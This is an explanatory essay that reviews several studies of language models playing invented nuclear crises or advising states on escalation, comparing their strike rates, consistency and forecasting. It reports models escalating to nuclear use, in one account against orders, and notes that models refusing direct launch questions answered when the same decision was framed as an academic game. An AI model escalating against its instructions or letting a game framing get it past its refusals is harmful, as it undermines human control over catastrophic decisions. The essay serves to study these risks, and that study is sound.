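*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. According to this second-hand account, better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders.

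### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (−95 points) through limited nuclear use (450) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the points.

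In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 points or more. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher rungs are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally moving an action up the ladder. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions.

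The rules explain part of this. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted as much weaker until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but no rule counted dead civilians against the winner. Some scenarios also included pressure to act, and one included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that never conceded under these rules might concede under others.

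Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's play a great deal. It reached 450 points in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. But the deadline games also had more threatening stories, such as an enemy about to strike first, and Payne acknowledges he can't fully separate the two effects.

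One of these games shows how an opponent's record can mislead. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would launch a conventional attack on the next. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. By the rule of three, even 18 turns without any strike would be consistent with a chance of a strike as high as one in six per turn, and that assumes the turn before the deadline was like the others. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise, but a pattern of restraint can mislead an opponent even if no one intends it to.

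### The same model in three studies

Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 in different settings. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. He ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 situations written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. Of these situations, 76 were about escalation, and each offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

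| GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|
| Make the last move when a launch wins and nobody can retaliate (Touchent) | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Lead a country through a crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Reached 450 points in 100% of games |
| Lead a country through a crisis without a deadline (Payne) | Reached 450 points in 17% of games |
| Advise a real country on one decision (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

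Some of these figures are closer than they look. By the exposure formula, a model that chose nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions would do so at least once in 33% of games with 20 decisions. A rate of 17% per game is therefore compatible with a rate below 2% per answer. The other gaps are too large to explain this way, and they suggest that the rules and the story matter at least as much as the model. A single figure for how often a model would use nuclear weapons means little without a description of the test.

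Some models also seem to distinguish games from real decisions. Touchent reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Their moves in games are therefore weak evidence of what they would advise in a real crisis. But an official who wanted advice that a model would normally refuse could describe the real crisis as a game.

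The language of the prompt also changed some decisions. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

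Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be the cause, and notes that Japanese has everyday words for pianos and streetcars that survived the bombs. He did not test this explanation. If it is right, it supports the claim that a model can learn from records of disaster, but it also means that a model reasoning in English may not use what it has learned.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine or a bias in the models, and the study can't show which.

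### Judging decisions without an outcome

None of these experiments can show that a decision was right, because there is no real outcome to compare it with. We would learn slowly even from real crises. If one way of handling a crisis led to war 10% of the time and another 30%, most crises would end peacefully either way, and it would take about 60 crises handled each way to tell the two apart reliably. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is therefore only slight evidence that Kennedy chose well.

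An agent's agreement with experts can't replace a test against real outcomes. Experts know a great deal about weapons, treaties and past leaders, but they have never seen a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states either, and they may share the agent's mistakes. Similarly, many firms held the same positions as LTCM in 1998, which made those positions more dangerous.

Consistency is easier to check. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on Monday and no escalation on Tuesday, given the same facts, at least one answer is probably poor advice. A commander may have reason to vary her choices, as with the two gates, but she should decide that herself rather than get it from an unstable adviser. A consistent model is not necessarily safe. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

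Forecasts made inside a game can be checked against what happens next. In Payne's games, between 51% and 66% of each model's forecasts of the opponent's next action were within 50 points of the actual one. Between 6% and 11% were too low by at least 200 points, which is more than twice the distance on the ladder from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats might hide a real attack, but it forecast only another threat, and GPT-5.2's move ended in all-out war. A model can therefore have respectable average accuracy and still miss the moves that matter most. It is unknown whether a model that forecasts other models well would also be good at forecasting what a frightened president would do.

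### What models and people can each contribute

Training on a wide range of text gives models an advantage. In a small sample of Jensen and colleagues' questions, a quarter of the answers written as advice to China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Payne's models wrote about credibility and the dangers of escalation in terms familiar from strategic theory, although nobody had given them detailed instruction in it.

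Models can also rehearse far more than people. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers, who met for 43 hours during the Cuban crisis. Models also don't get tired, although none of these studies measured how much fatigue harms decisions. Lamparth and colleagues think that cheap simulations could let governments test more ways of avoiding accidental escalation. But an invented crisis, like the floods generated for driverless cars, does not show how often real crises occur or how closely they will resemble it.

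One argument for relying on people is that they feel responsible for their decisions. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's 2021 history of war games at RAND in the 1950s, which found that games with more computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery attributes this to the empathy players develop when they feel the weight of a decision, and to the computer models' omission of the moral costs of war. Rivera and colleagues also cite studies in which human players were more cautious than their language models.

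People aren't always more cautious than language models, however. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, expert teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions took aggressive ones in the second move 65% of the time. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided without simulating a discussion, they were less aggressive than the experts. Players in a war game know that nobody will die, so their caution or aggression is uncertain evidence of what they would do in office.

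People can also know things that nobody has written down. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved more than a handful of missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Language models can read about Petrov, but they have no access to what today's officers have noticed about their equipment and never recorded.

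According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model may still draft the assessments and options those humans see. Officials who use a model can at least ask it the same question several times, in different words and languages, and distrust its advice when the answers change.
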